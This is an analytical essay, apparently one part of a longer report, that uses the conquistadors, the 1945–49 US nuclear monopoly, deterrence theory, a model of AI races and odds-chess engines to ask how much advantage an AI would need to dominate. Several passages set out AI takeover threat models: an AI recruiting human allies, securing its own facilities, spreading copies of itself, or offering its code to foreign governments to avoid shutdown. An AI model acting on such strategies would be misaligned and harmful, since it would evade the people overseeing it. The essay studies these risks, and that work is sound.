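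Hoffman argues that the allies' choice to join Cortés is evidence of how powerful Spanish technology was. They could not beat the Aztecs by themselves, he says, but Cortés's men could open a breach in the Aztec lines for thousands of others to pour through. Townsend adds that Cortés persuaded them in large part through terror. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first, and made peace after Cortés had burnt more than ten of their villages. During the siege, many allies left when the Aztecs captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards. In Cortés's account, they returned after a ship arrived with gunpowder and crossbows.

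Tlaxcala is an uncomfortable example for anyone who hopes that balancing will restrain AI. The Tlaxcalans were already balancing, but against the Aztecs, the strongest power they knew. A few hundred Spaniards looked like useful allies, and by the time they had become the greater danger, the empire that might have stopped them was gone. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies. Governments that see each other as the main threat could make a similar mistake with an AI that offered to help them win.

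But the reliance on local recruits also limits what we can conclude from the case. The coalition that took Tenochtitlan was large, perhaps as large as the army defending the city. Cortés did not need to be stronger than everyone else, but his side had to be strong enough to win, and most of its strength came from local recruits who could have refused to join. An AI in his position would likewise depend on human cooperation until it had other ways to get things done.

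### Was the lead really modest?

Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors' lead was moderate is more doubtful than his claims about disease and allies. Townsend notes that the campaign of 1521 had gone on for several weeks and numerous battles before Cortés lost his first Spaniard. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a Spanish gun, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour, while Spanish crossbow bolts and bullets went straight through the Aztecs' cotton armour. Three horses could turn a desperate situation into a rout of the Aztecs. Townsend thinks that Cortés or some later expedition was bound to win.

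Kokotajlo, replying to a similar point after his talk, said that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cotton because it was almost as good and more comfortable, and that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times. He is right that they were not invincible, but most of what gave the Spaniards their advantage on open ground was very old. A Roman legion also had iron weapons, cavalry and disciplined formations, so the Aztecs may have been well over a thousand years behind in military technology.

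In the Indian Ocean the lead was much smaller than in the Americas, as Kokotajlo says, and some of Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did. But he also achieved much less than Cortés and Pizarro. He captured ports rather than empires, and the great land powers of Asia outlasted him by centuries. Taking Malacca was more than trade by force, because it was an independent state with far more people than his fleet, but it was only a city.

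The political scientist J. C. Sharman thinks Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. The publisher's summary of his book *Empires of the Weak* at London Review Bookshop attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, their deference towards strong Asian and African states, and those states' lack of interest in the sea. According to a StrategyPage review of Sharman's case, Europeans held mostly small coastal footholds in Africa and Asia. Hoffman disagrees about the weapons, because Portuguese ships could bombard cities and beat larger fleets, and Portuguese forts could survive sieges by forces ten times the size of their garrisons. He and Sharman are closer to agreeing that Europeans were strong mainly on the water.

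Kokotajlo needs a case in which a force with a moderate lead conquered a much larger society, and none of the three clearly qualifies. Cortés and Pizarro overthrew empires, but with a very large lead in weapons and some help from disease. Albuquerque had a moderate lead and no help from disease, but he took cities on the edges of empires. The three conquests are good evidence that an AI would not need to outmatch all of humanity, but much weaker evidence that a slight advantage would be enough.

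### Peoples who had time to adapt

Some peoples of the Americas held out for centuries against the same invaders. Pedro de Valdivia, who had served under Pizarro, founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into the lands of the Mapuche. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had learned how the Spaniards used horses while working as Valdivia's groom, led the force that killed Valdivia in 1553. Mapuche fighters soon had cavalry of their own. After another victory in 1598, they drove the Spaniards out of seven towns, and in 1641 Spain recognised a frontier at the Biobío river. The Chilean army finally occupied the region between 1861 and 1883.

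The Comanche had no horses until the Spanish brought them to North America. By the mid-eighteenth century they were expert riders who bought guns from French and other traders, and they dominated the southern Great Plains for about a hundred years. Their last free bands surrendered to the United States Army in 1875.

Hoffman attributes the difficulty of conquering such peoples partly to their lack of hierarchy. Pizarro could paralyse the Inca state by seizing one man, but nobody could surrender on behalf of all the Mapuche. Division could therefore endanger a people by giving the invader allies, or protect it by leaving no centre to capture. Such peoples were also hard to conquer because horses breed, so a people that captures a few can soon have its own supply without needing the society that first tamed them.

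The Aztecs also tried to adapt. Townsend describes how they used captured lances, made longer spears against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two of the galleys into shallow water. But a captured cannon was useless without powder and training, so they sank it in the lake. The Mapuche had generations to adapt, while the Aztecs had two years between Cortés's landing and the siege.

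In tropical Africa disease worked against the Europeans, and as late as the 1870s they controlled only about a tenth of the continent. Hoffman also mentions the kingdom of Ndongo in Angola, which the Portuguese failed to conquer, though they took its last stronghold in 1671 after nearly a century of war. Barnett saw the late conquest of Africa as proof that germs mattered more than weapons. Kokotajlo thought it helped his own case, because if malaria kept Europeans out, Africa doesn't show that their technology and cunning failed. Both points are reasonable, but by the time Europeans had quinine, steamships and machine guns, some African states had modern weapons too. Ethiopia bought enough rifles to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, and stayed independent for another four decades.

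Most of the peoples who held out eventually lost. Adopting horses and guns delayed defeat but didn't close the gap permanently, because their opponents kept improving their own weapons and were supported by industry and growing populations.

### Why the military lead lasted

Europe's lasting lead is puzzling because gunpowder weapons spread widely. They came from China, the Ottomans made excellent artillery in the early sixteenth century, and Chinese infantry used volley fire about two centuries before Europeans did. European gunmakers and military experts sold their services across Asia. Yet by the late seventeenth century, Chinese, Japanese and Ottoman forces had fallen behind. Europeans held 35% of the world's land by 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun, and 84% by 1914.

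Hoffman explains this with an economic model of a tournament, a contest that drives people to enormous effort for a chance at a prize. Two rulers decide whether to fight over something valuable, such as territory, trade or glory, and in the simplest version the loser gets nothing. To compete, each has to pay a fixed cost for an army or navy and a tax system. Each can then improve his chances by spending more, but the political trouble caused by raising the money limits how much he spends.

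In early modern Europe, war offered rulers tempting prizes, while their subjects bore most of the costs. No major western European monarch lost his throne because of a defeat between 1500 and 1790, except in civil wars. The great powers were at war 71% of the time, on average, between 1550 and 1600, and war took between 40% and 80% of government budgets. All this fighting led to large improvements in gunpowder weapons, because they were new and had a lot of room for improvement, and armies and navies could learn from their mistakes.

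Constant war was not enough to make a region lead in military innovation. Fighting was incessant in eighteenth-century India, and its armies quickly adopted the latest weapons, but most of the innovations came from the West. Hoffman argues that Europe differed because its political history left several states able to raise huge sums and no single power able to end the contest among them.

This is a problem for people who expect the spread of AI to keep its power in check. Rivals could buy European cannons and hire European gunners, but what they bought was soon out of date. If AI behaves similarly, then copying last year's system will help a defender only when progress is slow or the older system is good enough. (The record of AI hacking in 2026 is a more direct test of how long such leads last.)

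A balance of power among rivals may not protect outsiders. European states restrained one another for centuries, and none gained a decisive strategic advantage over the rest, but this balance did not protect the Aztecs. Competition between those states produced the weapons that the Spanish used against them. Several AI systems or companies might likewise be evenly matched with each other while all of them pulled ahead of everyone else.

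### What decided the outcomes

Most of Cortés's army were local allies he gained because his opponents were divided, and disease weakened the people he attacked. Surprise mattered more in Peru, where Atahualpa let the Spaniards approach because he did not expect so few men to attack him. The advantage did not last. When Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536, his forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements.

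People today have at least considered that an AI might turn on them, while Atahualpa had no comparable warning about Pizarro. But people can be aware of a threat in general and still not know what to do about it. Moctezuma had lookouts watching the sea after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, and he sent artists to record the number of Cortés's men, horses and boats. According to Townsend, he still could not find out who these people were or how many more would follow.

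Ships continued to bring Cortés men and supplies. Townsend counts seven in mid-1520 and three more in early 1521, which Kokotajlo underestimates when he writes that Cortés's men were cut off from resupply. Cortés thought these ships so important that he built forts along the road to the sea before he attacked the capital. The Aztecs could destroy an expedition, but they could not reach Spain. An AI would depend on chips, electricity and data centres, all of which people currently control. If it moved against humanity today, it would be like an expedition whose home ports belonged to the enemy. It would be much safer once it had its own facilities, or human allies willing to run them.

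The time the weaker side had to learn probably mattered as much as anything. Kokotajlo later gave the example of Japan in the 1850s, which faced American warships it could not match. The Japanese government had followed events abroad for years, and the Dutch had told it the ships were coming. Its leaders kept well away from the visitors, and the country then modernised without falling under foreign rule. This suggests that a society can survive a large gap in technology if it understands its opponent and has a few decades to catch up.

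Japan also benefited from the Americans wanting trade more than conquest. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque all set out to take what they could and attacked as soon as they had the chance, but not everyone with a military lead does this.

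## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949: when a large lead did not become dominance

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It also had the world's largest economy, and the Second World War had done little damage to its territory, while the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people. Yet the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own bomb in those years. This large lead did not give the United States dominance, so anyone who expects an AI lead to bring dominance needs to explain what would be different.

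### A monopoly with few bombs

The American lead was weaker than it looked. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). In 1949 it had roughly 170. The early bombs were stored as parts, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Each bomb weighed about five tons, and through 1948 only about 30 bombers, all based in New Mexico, could carry them.

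In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. They did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe. The United States could therefore have done terrible damage without winning the war quickly, and its allies would have suffered many of the consequences.

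### Why the bomb bought little compliance

James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. At a conference in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, jokingly asked him whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Molotov conceded very little. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin thought any sign of fear would invite more pressure.

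Stalin also had good reason to doubt that the Americans would use the bomb over anything short of a major war. When Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, for example, destroying Moscow would have been a disproportionate response. American leaders also did not want another war. They had cut their armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million, and NSC 68, a 1950 government strategy paper, rejected an unprovoked attack partly because most Americans would find it unacceptable.

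The Berlin blockade was the most serious test of the monopoly. In June 1948, Soviet forces cut the road, rail and canal routes to the western half of the city. President Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, the same type that had bombed Hiroshima, but none of these aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. American and British planes flew in more than two million tons of food, coal and other supplies. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, having gained nothing from it.

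The bomb's contribution to this outcome is unclear. Fear of nuclear war may have been one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes. But the monopoly had not prevented the blockade, which the Western powers broke with cargo aircraft. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* credits the bomb with giving the United States unparalleled international influence. This may be true of its influence over allies who wanted protection. But against the Soviet Union, the bomb was probably more useful for deterring an attack than for forcing concessions, because a government can refrain from attacking without admitting that it gave in.

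The United States also failed to turn its lead into lasting control of the technology. In 1946 it proposed an international authority over atomic energy but planned to keep its own bombs until the system was working, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. *Are you really in a race?* attributes the failure of such plans to a lack of American interest and to Stalin's paranoia and distrust.

### How the lead ended

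The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed detailed information about its design to Soviet intelligence. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Less than two months earlier, the CIA had given mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

Espionage probably mattered less than this suggests. Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without it. Stolen designs saved Soviet engineers from mistakes, but the bottleneck was uranium, which they had to find, mine and process before a reactor could produce plutonium.

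The United States had about 300 bombs in 1950, against perhaps five Soviet ones, and it kept a very large lead for years afterwards. But each additional Soviet bomb made it harder for an American president to be sure of destroying them all, so the lead lost much of its value well before the Soviet Union caught up.

### The case that an AI lead would be different

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a lead in superintelligence to matter far more than the American nuclear lead did in the 1940s. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he describes billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, each smarter than the best human. He thinks they might compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. An opponent a few years behind would be like an army with horses and rifles facing one with jets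 and guided missiles.

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and its troops were dug in. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, sensors, stealth and tank sights. By his figures, the ground war took 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if AI systems were rapidly improving AI.

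These figures are only part of the explanation. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and about half of its 292 deaths came from accidents and other noncombat causes. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology alone could not account for such one-sided losses. In his view, better weapons had so much effect because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and coalition troops were skilled enough to exploit those mistakes.

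The Gulf War is still good evidence that a technological gap of a few decades can decide a battle between large armies, but it is weaker evidence that such a gap brings dominance. Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years because the coalition did not want to occupy Iraq. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so it could not threaten to destroy an American city.

Aschenbrenner does not think nuclear weapons would save a state that fell behind. He suggests that better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers, that millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage nuclear forces, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. These are guesses about future technology, but he argues that no single one has to come true, since a billion superintelligent scientists could look for others.

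In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that a state with a "strategic monopoly" in AI could reshape world affairs on its own terms (quoted in Amadori et al.), and they compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison fits a nuclear-armed rival badly, because the Aztecs could not retaliate against Spain.

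### Fearon's defence of deterrence

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could undo the effects of nuclear weapons. He explains why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Perry World House produced with RAND.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because they allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This makes the usual measures of power much less important. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. The vast American lead has not made it give up those weapons, or most of its other objectionable policies. Fearon says a conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, than a wrestling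 match, which the stronger side wins. The weaker side can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this, the leader in AI would need either a nearly perfect defence or a first strike that destroyed all of its opponent's weapons. Such a strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. An attacker with an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines would destroy all ten only about 60 percent of the time, and one surviving submarine might be enough to destroy several cities. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an operation in advance, so even a superintelligent planner would struggle to estimate its chance of success.

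The defender could also make the attack harder:

- It could add decoys and choose its movements at random, since no amount of intelligence can predict a coin toss without the necessary physical information.
- It could isolate its command systems from outside networks and use printed code tables.
- If AI made the oceans transparent to an enemy, submarines could patrol inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.
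- It could get around missile defences with underwater drones, or with small bombs smuggled into the enemy's country beforehand, much as criminals smuggle drugs.

Fearon also objects to the way people argue about these possibilities. If one side may credit AI with any power that physics allows, it can answer every countermeasure by inventing a new ability. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. Both points are fair. Fearon cannot show that no unknown technology would work, but a government would need much more than that possibility before risking its cities on one.

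His argument is strongest when the weaker state has time to respond. Many of his countermeasures use existing technology, but moving submarines to lakes or hiding bombs abroad would take months or years. If the leader's capabilities rose very quickly and in secret, its opponent might not know its deterrent was failing. But the leader would also need time to build drones and interceptors in enormous numbers, and rivals might notice the factories.

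Nuclear deterrence also does not protect every country. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from them, or take disputed land that a nuclear state did not consider vital. Some of his countermeasures would also be frightening. If rivals hid bombs in each other's ports, they would still deter each other, but a nuclear war could start by accident in many more ways.

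### Gradual progress, theft and sabotage

Even without nuclear weapons, a state might find it hard to get far enough ahead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability. They think a decisive strategic advantage might require a gap of many levels, such as 30 against 15, whereas the argument for racing often assumes that at some level a lead of one is enough. If they are right, a state with advanced AI could defeat a country with today's systems but still lack a decisive advantage over a rival one or two levels behind.

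They give several reasons why such a gap might not open. Further progress may become more expensive at the frontier, while followers can train their own systems on the leader's outputs. They add that rivals can steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves, and they place AI companies at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale. The highest level would protect against the best-resourced state attackers.

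In some ways, stolen model weights would be more useful than the secrets Fuchs gave the Soviet Union, which still had to find uranium and build reactors. A thief with enough suitable chips could run a stolen model almost immediately. But the copy, like the cannons Europe's rivals bought, would soon be out of date unless the thief improved it or kept stealing.

A state that was falling behind could also attack the leader's data centres. Stalin had no comparable way to stop work at Los Alamos. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making this threat the basis of deterrence, so that no state would dare to seek a monopoly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage might delay progress but not stop it for good, because better algorithms and chips would reduce the need for large data centres. If data centres became too secure for hackers and saboteurs, only missiles would be left, and using them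 against a nuclear power could start a nuclear war.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that AI can give a state dominance, but argue that a government might attack if it believed a rival was about to gain the power to destroy it. They suggest ways for the United States to reassure other states, but admit that a promise made before gaining overwhelming power might not bind it afterwards. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, favour preparing to withstand rivals' advances, whoever wins the race. Rendall and colleagues think officials' disbelief offers some protection, because those who regard superintelligence as science fiction, as many do, have little reason to start a war over it. But that protection would disappear if they changed their minds, and the same disbelief makes governments less likely to guard against losing control of AI.

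### How the gap affects the choice to race

Whether governments race depends partly on how far ahead one of them is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. In the model, a state that races is more likely to get there first, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which would be a catastrophe for both states. A state that pauses puts safety first and might still win, more slowly but without that risk.

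The model has four main quantities. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (losing is worth nothing). C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. Finally, σ is the uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and a higher σ makes the gap count for less. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is:

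1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, two equal states each have a 50 percent chance. If one pauses, the other is strongly tempted to race, because racing would raise its chance to 82 percent. With a gap of 0.2, the leader already has an 88 percent chance, and racing against a paused rival would raise it only to 97 percent. The weaker state can raise its chance from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses.

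The formulas that Roussel and colleagues derive give the value of C above which each state would do better to pause:

| State and situation | Equal states | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if its rival pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| Leader, if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Weaker state, if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Weaker state, if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

Equal states therefore race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. With a gap of 0.2, the leader pauses but the weaker state keeps racing when the harm is between 1.4 and 3.6 times the value of winning. Above 3.6 times, both pause, and trust matters less because the leader has no reason to race whatever its rival does.

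This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to have a large enough lead to use some of it for safety. But it also suggests that a leader's caution might encourage its rival to take more risks. If Fearon is right that winning would not bring dominance, W is lower and pausing is easier to justify. At a W of 0.7, two equal states could agree to pause once the harm from losing control exceeded about 0.8.

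The exact numbers mean little, since nobody can measure C and the 15 percent risk is a rough estimate from expert surveys. The model also assumes that the two governments agree about the danger and decide only once, while real governments may disagree and can change their policies as they learn more. Still, the finding that a larger gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the weaker state less willing is plausible, because it depends on how much each stands to gain from racing.

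### Could the AI dominate its owner?

So far the question has been whether a state with advanced AI could dominate other states. Unlike an atomic bomb, a superintelligence might pursue aims of its own. According to Amadori and colleagues, assumptions about whether superintelligence can be controlled separate people who expect the first state that has it to dominate the world from those who expect humanity to lose power altogether.

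A very rapid rise in AI capability would give a state its best chance of a decisive lead, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also leave less time to make the AI safe. A state that lost control of its AI would not have a decisive strategic advantage, however far ahead its technology was.

Rendall and colleagues argue that switching off such an AI might not work, because it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to keep it running. They also cite a suggestion that it might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Such a government would be in the position of the Tlaxcalans when they joined Cortés.

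They also describe how conflict could begin even if both sides would rather cooperate. People might fear that the AI was about to escape their control, and the AI might expect them to shut it down, so each would have a reason to act first. This is less likely if the AI is well aligned, but its owners might not be able to tell whether it is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, whether or not it was superintelligent.

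Fearon's defence of deterrence is of little help when the AI itself is the threat, and he says he has no considered view on that case. Nuclear weapons deter governments because governments have cities and people to lose. An AI might care about its data centres, but these would probably be in its owner's country, and copies of the AI might survive elsewhere. Cutting off its electricity would be a more credible threat than a nuclear strike, at least until the economy and the armed forces could no longer function without the AI. An AI also would not need to defeat its owner's nuclear forces if their commanders had come to rely on its advice.

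## Chess engines that start with fewer pieces: how much material a skill gap can replace

In odds chess, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. It is one of the few contests where we can measure both skill and resources, and see how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Players can remove a knight, keep everything else the same and play a thousand games. Cortés, by contrast, had better weapons, more experience and local allies all at once, and he fought his war only once, so it is hard to tell how much each advantage mattered.

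### Measuring skill and material

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of 400 points gives the stronger player an expected score of 0.91, and a gap of 800 points gives 0.99. International masters are usually rated around 2400, and a player must reach 2500 to become a grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal gives ratings of 2853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and 3549 for the engine Stockfish 14. By the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect about two points from 100 games against Stockfish on equal terms.

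Players traditionally count a pawn as one point of material, a knight or bishop as three, a rook as five and a queen as nine. In *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the volunteer project behind the free engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela) estimated that each point of material is worth roughly 70 Elo rating points. By this estimate, if Leela gives up one more point of material, a player about 70 Elo points weaker can hold it to an even score.

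This exchange rate is very rough. At 70 Elo points per point of material, a knight should be worth 210, but the same post puts the difference between losing a queen and trading a queen for a knight at over 400. Material is also worth more to better players. For this, titotal cites Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo and now runs Leela's odds bots. Kaufman thinks an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master but perhaps 50 to a typical eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece by accident anyway. Likewise, the value of people's advantage over an AI in factories and soldiers would depend on how well they used them.

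### From Komodo to Leela

Until a few years ago, engines could not give a grandmaster a whole piece and still win, except in very fast games. Komodo beat the former US champion Joel Benjamin 2.5–1.5 in 2017, but with smaller handicaps, such as giving him several extra moves at the start of one game (Copeland, *Komodo Coasts To Victory Over Benjamin*). In April 2020, Komodo gave the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon a full knight in a six-game match, with 15 minutes per player and 10 seconds more for each move. About three-quarters of predictions favoured the engine, including those of many grandmasters (Doggers, *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds*). Smerdon lost the first game after a blunder, then won the other five by playing solidly and trading pieces at the right moments.

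Titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, then tried Stockfish 14. Titotal won about 90% of the games when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without both bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal took around 50 games to get a first win. The AI safety educator Robert Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, where the grandmaster will win even if nobody can say how. Titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat something stronger than any grandmaster. Similarly, a rogue AI that people caught early might lose because people would have far more resources.

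Leela has since shown that engines can do far better than this. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes knight-odds matches against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings, David Navara in March 2024 and Awonder Liang that December. Between these matches, the project retrained Leela for odds games. Marcogio9 (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, reports how the new version did against another grandmaster, Aleksandr Lenderman. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, fared even worse, as Kaufman relates in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*

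In November 2025, 19 players played Leela in Jerusalem at classical speed for prize money, mostly with Leela starting without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* gives the results and compares them with Leela's fast games against the world's top 50. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes Kaufman's offer of $300 to the first strong titled player to win a series of 30 fast games in which Leela started without its queen and the opponent without a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong succeeded.

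In the table, 3+2 means that the human had three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Time control | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Navara, before retraining | Mostly 3+2 | 10 | 30% |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15+10 | 18 | 83% |
| Knight | Liang | Mostly 3+2 | 14 | 68% |
| Knight | Nakamura | 3+2 | 16 | 88% |
| Rook | World top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 59 | 75% |
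| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | 90+30 | 31 | 71% |
| Queen for knight | Xiong | 3+1 | 34 | 41% |

Even queen odds (the engine starts without its queen), which titotal found easy against Stockfish, have become difficult. By the end of 2025, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that a player needed to be close to international master strength to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz (games of a few minutes).

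### Playing for mistakes

An ordinary chess engine chooses its moves by assuming the best possible replies. When it starts a knight down, every plan loses against perfect replies, so nothing in its calculation favors a confusing position, and it plays too simply. Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about engines, explains that finding the best moves matters much less in odds chess than keeping up the tension, even if that means giving up another pawn or two.

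Leela's developers first used a setting called Contempt, which makes the engine calculate as if its opponent were weaker. They then trained Leela's neural network, which judges positions, on knight-odds games against an engine that imitated strong human play. In 3+2 games, Navara scored 75% against the Contempt version, while Liang scored 20% against the retrained one. By the Elo formula, Leela gained about 430 points, though 16 games can give only a rough figure.

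Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, allowed for mistakes in the search itself. Leela chooses a move by building a tree of possible continuations, and as the tree grows, it finds better replies for the opponent as well as better moves for itself. Joshi's version stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position. From then on, it picks each reply at random, in proportion to how often it had picked that reply before. The imagined opponent therefore keeps making the mistakes of somebody who has thought only briefly, while the engine goes on looking for ways to exploit them. These were the two versions' winning percentages against a fixed opponent at queen odds:

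| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, Leela played worse when it examined far more than 800 positions, because the search found a perfect opponent's replies to its traps and Leela stopped setting them. Joshi's paper is a single-author preprint, but Leela's developers had already found that they had to limit the search at queen odds. Joshi reports that the new method raised the bots' ratings against people online by about 150 Elo points.

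Leela does more than exploit human weaknesses. Its retraining gave it experience with missing pieces, which earlier networks handled badly. According to Leela Chess Zero, those networks sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as if missing bishops were still on the board. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman (2025) argues that avoiding exchanges when behind is right against any opponent, because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. He says that odds bots also do much better than normal engines against other bots, at least those that learned from human games.

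Either way, titotal's experiment is better evidence about Stockfish than about the limits of skill, because nobody had built Stockfish to play without a queen. Tests of AI systems against people with more resources might underestimate those systems for the same reason. But Leela's developers could use a huge number of human games and repeat the contest as often as they liked. An AI trying to overpower humanity would have plenty of text about people to learn from, but it might have hardly any chance to practise.

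### Time to think

Leela plays at blitz speed even when its opponent has hours, so its results show how much people gain from thinking longer. At rook odds, its score was worth a rating of 2909 in blitz games against the world's top 50 and 2321 in classical games in Jerusalem. That difference is nearly 600 points, and Leela Chess Zero puts the usual improvement in human play between blitz and classical chess at around 500, so extra time may help only slightly more in odds games than in ordinary ones. The comparison is imperfect because the top-50 players were far stronger than those in Jerusalem. Many of the Jerusalem players were also young and probably better than their ratings, in which case Leela deserved a higher classical rating and the true difference is smaller.

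Benjamin's match in January 2025 also suggests that more time helps the human player. With 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, he led Leela 4–3 at knight odds with one game left (Kaufman, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, 2025). Nakamura is a much stronger player, but he took only two points from 16 games with three minutes plus two seconds per move. Even one extra second per move seems to help. In the queen-for-knight challenge, Leela performed over 100 Elo points better when people didn't have that second, though most people had already practised at the faster speed before they played the slower games, which may explain part of the difference.

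Even with plenty of time, people had to play very accurately to beat Leela. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured with Stockfish, and some players lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Leela kept the positions so complicated that one serious error often made the game close, and smaller errors then lost it.

These results suggest that people would do better in a slow conflict with AI than in a fast one, provided the AI gained nothing from the delay. Leela did not think longer when its opponents had more time, but Joshi's experiment suggests it would have played much better if it had. The benefit people got from a slower game might therefore shrink or disappear if both sides had longer to think.

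### How far skill can go

With a large enough handicap, even the best engine loses to almost anybody. A commenter under *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter used a method much like Smerdon's, keeping pieces defended and trading them when possible. Once Leela had only one or two pieces left, the commenter could check each of its few possible moves for danger.

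The post collects Leela's games on the chess website Lichess and compares the results at many handicaps, up to a missing queen and both rooks. According to the post, the data probably overstate Leela's strength, because players who start winning stop or choose a smaller advantage, while losing players often keep trying. Some also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. Ordinary players can therefore probably beat it with a smaller advantage than the raw results would imply.

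But the handicap at which Leela starts to lose keeps growing. *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded* reports that the developers first expected it to be competitive without one knight against players rated around 2400 in Lichess blitz. By July 2025, it was beating such players overwhelmingly without two knights.

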